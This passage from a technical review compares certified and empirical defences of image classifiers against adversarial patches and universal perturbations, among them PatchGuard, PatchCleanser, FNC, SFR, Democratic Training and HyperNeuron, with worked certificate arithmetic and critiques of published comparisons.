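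A norm limit could still be useful on transformers if the network kept its own high-norm tokens separate from the image tokens. Darcet and colleagues add a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input during training. The image tokens then no longer have extreme norms at the output, and a DINOv2 trained this way scored 84.8% on ImageNet, compared with 84.3% without registers. Darcet and colleagues had to retrain the network, but Jiang and colleagues achieve a similar effect in a finished one by redirecting the neurons responsible for the extreme norms to a single added token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that registers move the concentration of attention but do not remove it. That would be enough for a patch defence, because a defender could exempt the registers and limit only the image tokens, where an extreme norm would again be suspicious. None of these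 papers tests the combination, and an attacker could respond by making the patch's tokens resemble the registers in direction while keeping their norms low.

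## Clipping local evidence with a proof of robustness

The accuracies that Yu and colleagues measured for FNC hold only for the patches their attacks found. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the label, whatever the patch shows and wherever the attacker puts it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended network labels correctly and for which this proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, so a better optimiser cannot reduce it.

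*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits how much each location of the final grid can add to a class score. *PatchGuard* treats this as a special case of a more general design and adds a mask that removes the most suspicious part of the grid.

### Few locations, each with a limited say

A network with global average pooling would get the same result by computing class scores at every location and averaging those, because both steps are linear. The score of a class at one location is that location's evidence for the class. Clipped BagNet replaces each piece of evidence u with

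tanh(0.05u − 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. Evidence of 20 becomes 0, 40 becomes 0.76 and 100 becomes 0.999, so an attacker who pushes the value to 1,000 gains practically nothing more.

Such a limit is useful only if the patch affects few locations. Both defences therefore use BagNet, a relative of ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 convolutions replace many of the 3 × 3 ones. Each location of its final grid depends on a square of the image that is only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. If this receptive field is r pixels wide, neighbouring fields are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the patch can affect at most

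⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

locations in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For BagNet-17 the stride s is 8. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, affects at most ⌈48/8⌉ = 6 locations in each direction. That makes 36 of the grid's 26 × 26 = 676 locations.

### The certificate in numbers

Suppose for simplicity that all evidence lies between 0 and 1. At each affected location, the attacker can at most lower the evidence for the correct class from 1 to 0 and raise the evidence for another class from 0 to 1, which moves the gap between the two by 2. Over 36 locations, the gap moves by at most 72. If the evidence adds up to 210 for "school bus" and to no more than 130 for any other class, the gap is at least 80, so the patch cannot change the label. This is true whatever the patch shows and however the attacker computed it.

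A sharper version counts only the evidence that the patch cannot affect. On the 36 affected locations, a wrong class can gain a lead of at most 36. The image is safe if, for every possible position of the patch, the correct class leads by more than 36 on the remaining 640 locations. Clipped BagNet uses this version, but its evidence ranges from −1 to 1, so the required lead is twice the number of affected locations, or 72 for this patch.

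By the same count, an attacker can affect more locations by splitting the patch. Two patches of 23 × 23 pixels have about the same total area as one of 32 × 32, but they can affect 50 locations (5 × 5 each) instead of 36. A certificate for one patch does not cover this attack, though the defender can compute a new one with the higher number. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which extends certification to object detectors, uses clipping by default and notes that PatchGuard's masking has only limited robustness against multiple patches.

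### Removing the strongest window

PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero but puts no upper limit on evidence by default. For each class, it finds the 6 × 6 window with the most evidence for that class, removes that window's evidence and adds up the rest.

Let t be a wrong class's evidence outside the patch's window, e the evidence that the patch creates inside it, and e′ the evidence that the mask deletes. The mask always deletes the strongest window, so e′ is at least as large as e, and the class is left with

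t + e − e′ ≤ t

If the mask covers the patch, it removes all the evidence the patch created. If it covers another window, that window held at least as much evidence as the patch's window. Either way, the attacker cannot raise the wrong class above t.

The correct class can lose evidence twice, first when the attacker erases what lies under the patch and again when the mask deletes the strongest remaining window. To certify an image, the defender checks all 21 × 21 = 441 positions of the affected window. At each position, the correct class's remaining evidence must be at least as large as the value of t for every other class.

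Suppose the correct class has total evidence of 100, the runner-up has 50, and no window contains more than 20 of the correct class's evidence. With evidence clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and no mask, a patch might reduce the correct class to 80 and raise the runner-up to 86, so the image can't be certified. With the mask, the runner-up stays at 50 or below and the correct class keeps at least 60, so the image is certified. Masking does worse when the object is small, because two windows may hold 70 of the correct class's 100, in which case only 30 may remain.

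On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 86.7% of images against 2% patches. Without the mask it certified none, because nothing limited the patch's evidence. Clean accuracy was 95.0% with the mask and 95.5% without it. The defender has to choose the largest patch size in advance, but overestimating it only slightly reduces the share of images certified. A mask sized for 3% patches certified 87.1% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size.

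### Why FNC has no such proof

ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Its final grid has 7 × 7 locations, 32 pixels apart. For a 32-pixel patch the formula gives

⌈(32 + 483 − 1) / 32⌉ = 17

which exceeds the width of the grid, so the patch can affect all 49 locations. If the evidence lies between 0 and 1, the gap between two classes is never more than 49, while the patch could move it by 98. No image can pass.

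FNC's derivation relies on the much smaller effective receptive field, but a proof requires the influence of pixels outside that field to be zero or below a known limit. An attacker's patch can also have a large effect on distant locations. When *PatchGuard* tested optimised patches covering 3% of the pixels on an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of locations that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%.

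Applying FNC to BagNet would not be enough to obtain a certificate, because the patch can still raise FNC's limit by raising the average feature norm. That average also connects locations that BagNet keeps separate, so a patch in one corner changes the length of every clipped vector and can affect more than 36 locations.

A fixed limit c would remove both problems. With class weights w(y) and w(ŷ), a feature vector no longer than c can favour the wrong class ŷ over the correct class y by at most

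c · ‖w(y) − w(ŷ)‖

at its location. Multiplying this by the number of affected locations gives the lead that the correct class needs elsewhere. This variant would be a certified relative of FNC, but the defender would have to choose c and accept BagNet's accuracy. Yu and colleagues criticise PatchGuard for needing a special network, and FNC does work in widely used ones. In exchange, its robustness there is measured and not proved.

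### What the guarantee cost in 2020 and 2021

The next table gives ImageNet results for a single square patch. *PatchGuard* reports the figures for both defences.

| Patch area | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, certified | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 13.4% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% | 19.7% |

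Most of PatchGuard's loss in clean accuracy comes from using BagNet-17, which reaches 56.5% undefended, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Masking removes only another one to two points. The size of the receptive field involves a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. On ImageNette with 2% patches, the 33-pixel version had higher clean accuracy than the 17-pixel one (96.3% against 95.0%) but slightly lower certified accuracy (86.0% against 86.7%), because each patch affected more locations.

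PatchGuard's lead over Clipped BagNet is also partly due to training. Its BagNet was trained to classify images with the correct class's strongest window removed, which resembles the certificate's worst case. With ordinary training, PatchGuard certified 13.3% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, about half as many as with this special training.

FNC's measured accuracy of 59.5% against 5% patches is far higher than any figure in the table, and FNC may be the better choice for someone who expects only attacks like those tested. But PatchGuard's 26.0% is its accuracy against the worst possible 2% patch, and its accuracy against a typical one may be much higher.

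### Covering the patch in the image

Newer defences mask pixels instead of using BagNet. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022, uses masks large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The defender certifies a clean image if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it produces the same image as masking the clean one, so the label stays correct whichever second mask the defender adds. A wrong label cannot stay the same under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label. PatchCleanser can therefore find the correct label without knowing where the patch is, and it works with any classifier.

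PatchCleanser needs much more computation than PatchGuard. With 36 masks, it runs the network 666 times per image, once for each mask and once for each of the 630 pairs. PatchGuard needed one run and took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a family of defences that includes PatchCleanser and lets the defender trade accuracy for speed.

The best recent results on ImageNet come from vision transformers. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a single round of masks followed by a vote, and also report figures for PatchCleanser. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare their method with PatchCURE, which they consider the best masking defence. All results are for patches covering about 2% of the image.

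| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

An undefended transformer in the CertMask tests scored 84.8%, so PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Zhou and colleagues also tested a competing defence that takes a vote among predictions from partial views of the image. It reached 71.4% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy.

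The published theorems do not establish CertMask's 75.5% as a guarantee. Lyu and colleagues prove that at least six masks cover each patch, but not that the vote then returns the correct label. If the masked images disagree, CertMask returns a class with exactly six votes if there is one, and otherwise the majority class. Suppose there are 100 masks, and the six that cover the patch yield the correct label. If an attacker makes 93 of the other 94 images come out as "toaster" and leaves one correct, the correct class gets seven votes. No class has exactly six, so "toaster" wins. Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for what a defender can guarantee.

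MRCert scores lower but offers a different guarantee. The usual certificate starts from a clean image, whereas a deployed system may receive one that already carries a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCURE's test can never certify an image whose patch has changed the undefended network's label, even if PatchCURE recovers the correct label. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks so that it can certify such images. In a test with real 32-pixel patches, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of the images that had fooled the undefended network.

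These results also depend heavily on training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, for patches covering 2.4% of a traffic sign image, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images with a normally trained ResNet-50. Training the model on masked images raised this to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. With the normally trained model, PatchCleanser still labelled 74.6% of images correctly under an actual attack, but that attack did not take the defence into account.

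A defender who only needs a warning can use certified detection, which guarantees that a successful patch triggers an alarm but does not recover the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a method that certifies almost all the images it classifies correctly. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) relaxes the guarantee differently, proving only that the correct label stays among the network's top few predictions. PatchGuard's certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image rises from 26.0% to 52.9% when the correct label can be anywhere in the top five.

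### Certificates for universal perturbations

A universal perturbation affects all 676 locations of BagNet's grid, so a mask would have to cover the whole image to cover it. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, obtain a certificate by retraining the network. They compute a perturbation for each image in a batch, add it to the other images, and train the network to classify these correctly for a small range of values around every pixel. They use the other images because a perturbation that fools only one image is not a universal threat. A separate program then takes the test images in groups of five and proves how many in each group must stay correct when all five receive the same perturbation. The average over the groups also holds for a perturbation shared by the entire test set, since every group receives it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of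 up to 8 per colour value, this certified accuracy was 39.9% and clean accuracy was 63.1%. A network trained with Shafahi and colleagues' method had 94.3% clean accuracy but only 0.9% certified accuracy. The program could not rule out a successful attack on the other 99%, but such an attack may not exist. Xu and Singh report no results for full-size ImageNet. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version, certified accuracy was 26.3% with changes of at most 1, a tenth of the usual limit in the tests of SFR.

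## A 2025 comparison of regeneration, clipping and retraining

Neither SFR nor FNC has certified robustness, so a defender has to choose between them on measured results. However, SFR has mostly been tested against universal perturbations and FNC against universal patches. Sun and colleagues tested SFR, FNC (which they call CFN) and FNC's successor, FNS, against targeted universal perturbations, and compared all three with their own method, Democratic Training. This method keeps the architecture and adjusts the existing weights.

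### Low entropy and how to train against it

Democratic Training is based on how evenly the neurons of a layer respond to an image. If the layer's outputs are χ₁ to χ_d, Sun and colleagues convert them into shares with the softmax function and compute the Shannon entropy of the result:

pₖ = exp(χₖ) / Σⱼ exp(χⱼ)

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

For a layer of d neurons, the entropy is highest, at log d, when all neurons are equally active, and approaches zero when one neuron dominates. In the last pooling layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons, the entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for attacked images. These values are equivalent to the entropy of about 1,200 and 280 equally active neurons, respectively.

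Clean and attacked images had nearly the same entropy in the early layers. A gap appeared in the middle layers and was clear in the deep ones. When Sun and colleagues gave the network the perturbation alone, the entropy in the deep layers was also low, and close to that of the attacked images. This fits the view of Zhang, Benz and colleagues that the perturbation is the dominant feature and the image is the noise.

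This entropy also depends on how large the activations are. Four neurons with outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an entropy of 0.92. If a perturbation triples all four outputs, the entropy falls to 0.05. FNC misses this kind of change when it happens at every location.

Sun and colleagues use the observation to generate training images:

1. Take a batch of clean images from a set no larger than 5% of the training data.
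2. Change the pixels of each image in the direction that lowers the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer. Repeat this for several steps of size ε/4, and cut off any total change above ε.
3. Compute the loss α · L(low-entropy images) + (1 − α) · L(clean images), where L is the cross-entropy with the correct labels.
4. Update the network's weights to reduce this loss.

The procedure needs neither a universal perturbation nor a target class. It closely resembles adversarial training, since every image receives its own harmful change, but this change lowers entropy instead of raising the error.

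Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning with the same number of steps and images did much worse. Its accuracy under attack was 0.295, or 0.464 when the defender knew the target class. Fine-tuning on ten ready-made universal perturbations for the known target reached 0.476. These fine-tuning runs were short and used little data, so they provide little evidence about full retraining like that of Shafahi and colleagues.

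### Seven networks and one targeted attack

For each of seven networks, Sun and colleagues computed eight perturbations with randomly chosen target classes, using the 2020 attack by Zhang, Benz and colleagues. They used the usual limit of 10/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The next table gives the accuracy on clean images before any repair, and the accuracy and attack success rate with and without Democratic Training.

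| Network and images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, undefended | Adversarial accuracy, repaired | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.134 | 0.617 | 0.714 | 0.002 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.431 | 0.701 | 0.077 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.195 | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 0.99 | 0.035 | 0.894 | 0.997 | 0.004 |
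| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 (objects) | 0.85 | 0.059 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.89 | 0.236 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.048 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.154 | 0.860 | 0.933 | 0.031 |

For the rival defences they report only averages.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Adversarial accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.794 | 0.126 | |
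| FNS | 0.623 | 0.149 | −0.013 |
| FNC | 0.559 | 0.150 | −0.073 |
| Democratic Training | 0.028 | 0.693 | −0.02 |
| SFR | 0.011 | 0.468 | −0.022 |
| DensePure | 0.010 | 0.802 | −0.121 |

*DensePure* (2022) describes a defence that cleans the image without changing the classifier. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noise back into natural images, cleans the image several times with different random seeds. The classifier labels each version, and the defence returns the most common label. The method was originally designed for certified robustness against changes of limited Euclidean length. Its main drawback is running time, because every image needs many passes through the diffusion model.

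### What the averages cover

The figures for the undefended networks and for Democratic Training are averages over all seven networks. Sun and colleagues do not state which networks the other four rows cover, and the size of Democratic Training's lead over SFR depends heavily on this. If SFR's 0.468 covers all seven, the lead is 22 points. If it covers only the three ImageNet networks, where Democratic Training averages 0.532, the lead is about 6 points. Borkar and colleagues developed SFR on ImageNet.

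The DensePure row almost certainly does not cover all seven. Its accuracy under attack is 0.802, and its clean accuracy is 0.121 below that of the undefended networks. Unless the attack improves accuracy, those networks must have had an average clean accuracy of at least

0.802 + 0.121 = 0.923

The average over all seven is 0.826, and no selection that includes an ImageNet network reaches 0.923. CIFAR-10 alone would fit, since its clean accuracy is 0.93. If only CIFAR-10 was used, the fair comparison is with Democratic Training's 0.860 on CIFAR-10, and DensePure's apparent lead of 11 points becomes a deficit of 6.

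The same problem affects TRADES, an established form of adversarial training that Sun and colleagues list with an adversarial accuracy of 0.816 and a clean loss of 0.110. They describe the surrounding results as averages over six networks, but those networks have an average clean accuracy of 0.808. The rankings near the top of the comparison are therefore unreliable. FNC and FNS are so far behind that a different choice of networks is unlikely to change their ranking.

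### SFR misses the target but often misses the right label too

With SFR, 1.1% of attacked images received the label the attacker wanted, fewer than with Democratic Training. But only 46.8% received the correct label, so about half received a different wrong label. The networks would have mislabelled some of these images without the attack. If the average covers all seven networks, their clean accuracy with SFR is about 80%, and the attack causes about a third of all images to lose their correct label.

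Sun and colleagues describe SFR's performance as comparable to that of their own method, which is true of the attack success rate but not of the accuracy. In this test, SFR worked well enough for a door lock that must never mistake a stranger for one particular employee, but on average it gave the right answer less than half the time.

The result is far below the scores Borkar and colleagues published, where SFR restored at least 94% of clean accuracy against patterns made for the same network. One likely reason is that they trained the units only on untargeted patterns. A unit could weaken a targeted pattern enough to stop the network from predicting the target class, but still fail to recover the image's own features.

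Another possible reason is how Sun and colleagues set up SFR. They mention its 25 original and 2,000 synthetic perturbations, but not how many units they inserted, which layers they inserted them in, or how much data they used to train the units. Borkar and colleagues never tested MobileNet, ShuffleNetV2 or WideResNet, so testing SFR on those networks would require newly trained units. Poorly trained units would lower SFR's score however good the design is.

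### Norm clipping against the wrong attack

FNC reduced the attack success rate from 0.794 to 0.559 but raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Most of the images that were no longer classified as the target class must therefore have been assigned to another wrong class. FNS lowered clean accuracy less than FNC did, but it also stopped fewer attacks.

Yu and colleagues designed both layers to defend against patches, and the theory behind the layers does not cover dense perturbations. Sun and colleagues conclude that limiting feature norms does little against targeted universal perturbations. Their figures support this, but do not show how well the layers defend against patches.

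The comparison includes a patch test for Democratic Training, but not for FNC or FNS. Democratic Training raised the average accuracy of six networks from 0.232 to 0.685 against LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image, and cut the attack success rate from 0.601 to 0.014. It is surprising that training on faint changes to the whole image helps this much against a patch with no limit on its pixel values.

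Results from separate papers cannot replace a direct comparison. The repaired ResNet-50 scored 0.677 in the 2025 test against patches covering 2% of the image, while FNC scored 0.595 in 2021 against patches covering 5%. The 2021 attacker also optimised the patches with the clipping layers in place, whereas Sun and colleagues appear to have made theirs for the original networks.

They also don't report their settings for FNC and FNS, including the threshold, where they placed the layers and which of FNS's three functions they used. The settings that jschenthu published are for patch attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and VOC 2007, so Sun and colleagues would have had to choose their own for the other datasets. FNC loses 7.3 points on clean images, more than it lost on any of the three ImageNet networks in the 2021 tests with α = 1.1. This could be because the networks are different, or because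 the batch normalisation statistics weren't updated after the layers were inserted.

### Attacks on the repaired network

Sun and colleagues tested only Democratic Training against attacks aimed at the defended network. They computed new targeted perturbations for six networks repaired with this method, using the same attack and targets as before. The average attack success rate was 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on ShuffleNetV2. Accuracy under attack averaged 48.6%, down from 66.5% on the same networks with the old perturbations.

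That 48.6% is very close to SFR's 46.8%, but Sun and colleagues do not say which networks they used to compute the perturbations in the SFR test. If the networks included the regeneration units, SFR did about as well as Democratic Training under comparable conditions. If they reused the perturbations made for undefended networks, SFR is clearly weaker. Reuse would also be the worse possibility for FNC, because its layers would then have failed against an attacker who did not know about them.

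A further test gives the attacker a way to avoid the entropy drop. The attacker minimises

(1 − ρ) · L(x + v, t) − ρ · H(x + v)

where L is the error with respect to the target class t, and a larger ρ puts more weight on keeping the entropy H high. On the undefended ResNet-50, this worked almost for free. With ρ = 0.5, the entropy of attacked images was 7.07, practically the same as for clean ones, and the success rate was 75.9%, compared with 76.4% for ρ = 0.

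A universal perturbation can therefore succeed without lowering the entropy. The drop is a common side effect that the attacker can remove, which weakens the explanation behind Democratic Training. However, the attack's success rate on the repaired network stayed at or below 0.1% for every value of ρ, so the method seems to protect through something more general than its treatment of low-entropy images.

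Results for untargeted attacks support the same conclusion. On VGG19, the entropies of clean and attacked images overlapped, so the training had no clear difference in entropy to counter. It still reduced the fooling ratio from 94.3% to 55.9% on VGG19, and from 90.7% to 30.0% on average across six networks. A plausible explanation is that training on any strong, image-specific changes makes a network less sensitive to universal ones, and that lowering the entropy is an efficient way to produce such changes.

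The test with ρ is weaker than it looks, however. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary attack, which had a success rate of 0.1% on the repaired ResNet-50, while the attack computed on the repaired network itself reached 11.5%. Sun and colleagues therefore seem to have computed the entropy-preserving perturbations on the original network. An attacker who optimised against the repaired weights while controlling the entropy might do better than either attack.

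Democratic Training also works less well against stronger patterns. It used changes of up to 10 per colour value. When Sun and colleagues raised the attacker's limit to 15, accuracy on ResNet-50 fell from 0.617 to 0.364 and the attack's success rate rose to 11.5%. SFR lost only a few points on CaffeNet after the same increase, but that test used an untargeted pattern from the original algorithm.

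### New layers or new weights

Sun and colleagues object to SFR, FNC and FNS because all three change the network's architecture. They argue that this can lengthen development and complicate integration, citing a general book on automated machine learning, but give no example of a system where inserted layers caused problems. The concern is reasonable for a network that runs on specialised hardware or through software that supports only a fixed list of standard models. It is less convincing for SFR's units, which consist of ordinary convolutions, than for a clipping layer that needs the norm of every feature vector.

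Their other objection is SFR's preparation time. SFR needs 25 perturbations, and computing one with the original algorithm took them more than 40 minutes, so the full set would take about 17 hours. Democratic Training repaired the same network in under 10 minutes. But Borkar and colleagues allow the perturbations to come from any existing attack. An attack 13 times faster, as Shafahi and colleagues measured for sPGD, would cut the 17 hours to about 80 minutes. Several machines can also compute the perturbations in parallel, because each is independent of the others.

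The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. Sun and colleagues assume the defender received the network from someone else and has only a small set of clean images. Borkar and colleagues trained their units on the full ImageNet training set, and it is unknown how well SFR works with a twentieth of that data.

The comparison leaves out one advantage of SFR, which is that it does not change the original weights. A developer can insert the units into a network that has already been tested and approved, and remove them if they cause problems. Fine-tuning replaces the approved network with a new one. Average accuracy may fall by only 2 points, but some predictions will change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the developer has to repeat any tests that depended on the old behaviour. SFR's units can also change predictions, so the network needs testing with them in place,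 but SFR is easier to undo.

Democratic Training adds no computation once the repair is finished, whereas regeneration units and clipping layers run on every image. For a network that will label billions of images, this extra computation may matter more than the hours spent preparing the defence.

### A detector that uses the same activations

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) found in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that dense perturbations produce unusually strong activations. FNC nevertheless fails against them. Their detector, HyperNeuron, uses abnormally high activation to detect both universal perturbations and patches, and rejects the image instead of repairing it.

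HyperNeuron summarises each feature map by one number, A, which is either the mean or the standard deviation of its values. From 50,000 clean training images, the defender computes the usual level μ and spread σ of that number for every filter. For a new image, the detector calculates

z = (A − μ) / σ

for each filter, averages the highest of these scores, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. Co and colleagues set the threshold so that each detector flags 5% of clean images.

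In tests with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the mean at the eighth of the network's 16 residual blocks worked best for detecting universal perturbations, while the standard deviation at the last block worked best for detecting patches. The table shows the share of attacked images that pass the detector and receive a wrong label, and the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

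| Defence | Wrong under universal perturbations | Wrong under patches | Correct on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 88.7% | 76.1% |
| HyperNeuron, mean only | 14.4% | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| HyperNeuron, standard deviation only | 78.9% | 11.4% | 74.2% |
| HyperNeuron, both | 13.5% | 11.1% | 72.9% |
| SFR | 29.8% | 38.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial training | 48.7% | 78.9% | 53.8% |

Neither the mean nor the standard deviation is enough by itself. Suppose, for example, that a 7 × 7 feature map has the value 1 everywhere. A dense perturbation that raises every value to 1.5 increases the mean by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation at zero. A patch that raises a single value to 15 increases the mean by only 0.29 but raises the standard deviation to about 2.

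FNC responds to the second change but not the first, because it compares each location with the others in the same image. HyperNeuron compares the image with a stored record of clean ones. HyperNeuron's results therefore agree with FNC's theory of patches, and indicate that FNC's weakness is its moving limit, not the idea that universal attacks cause strong activations. They also fit the entropy results, because the pooled features that Sun and colleagues examined are the means of the last feature maps, and the entropy falls when a few of those means become very large.

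A detector has an easier task than a clipping layer, though, because it only has to detect that something is wrong, while a repair must leave enough of the image's own features to identify the object. An attacker may also be satisfied if the system rejects every image that carries the pattern.

The stored record does not stop an attacker who knows about it. Co and colleagues optimised universal perturbations against the mean-based detector, adding a penalty for every feature map whose mean exceeded its usual level. On average, the attack regained 53% of the success it had without a defence, but the new perturbations were much less effective on an undefended network.

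In an earlier outside test by Co and colleagues, SFR labelled about 70% of images correctly under universal perturbations, against 46.8% in the 2025 comparison by Sun and colleagues. Much of the gap could be due to the attacks Co and colleagues used, which were a mixture of targeted and untargeted patterns, patterns made for other networks and computer-generated noise textures. They also found that SFR handled the noise textures less well than the patterns optimised by gradient steps, another sign that its units cope best with attacks like those they were trained on.

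SFR also reduced errors under patches from 88.7% to 38.4%, although Borkar and colleagues had trained it only on faint patterns. This result may overstate SFR's robustness, because Co and colleagues aimed their defence-aware attack only at HyperNeuron. They also report SFR under the general heading of ResNet models. If they used the ResNet-152 that Borkar and colleagues published, the patches were generated on a different network and would have failed partly because they transferred poorly.

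### Attacks since 2023

Universal attacks have continued to improve. *LymphNode* (2026), which uses a universal perturbation to lock a network against unauthorised users, lists SGA, DM-UAP and RobustUAP among recent advances. SGA (2023) combines the gradients of many small batches before each update, which helps the attacker avoid weak solutions. DM-UAP (2025) also varies the network's weights and the training images during optimisation, so the perturbation does not depend on one fixed version of either.

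Sun and colleagues tested SGA, but again only against their own method. SGA succeeded on 79.0% of images on six undefended networks and 2.9% on the repaired ones, where accuracy was 66.2%. These perturbations were also made before the repair. SFR, FNC and FNS appear to have no published results against SGA or DM-UAP.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) describes an attack that would be a particularly useful test of FNC. The attack needs no images because it takes its training samples from the unfinished perturbation, and it maximises the activations of the network's convolutional layers. At a perturbation limit of 10, the pattern made for ResNet-152 changed 85.7% of that network's labels. After JPEG compression it still changed 58.6%, compared with 39.9% for an earlier attack of the same type.

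The same pattern changed only 19.8% and 13.1% of labels on two adversarially trained networks. Those networks also have a different architecture, so the low figures partly reflect poor transfer. Lee and colleagues did not test any defence that repairs or limits features. Their attack increases activations throughout the network, so HyperNeuron should detect it easily, but it should be hard for FNC to suppress if the increase is spread evenly over the image.

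*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) instead uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate patterns and keeps the best. This search can work from the network's outputs alone, so the small gradients behind a clipping layer would not hinder it. Using it to search for patches against FNC could help show whether the layer removes effective patches or only makes them harder to find.
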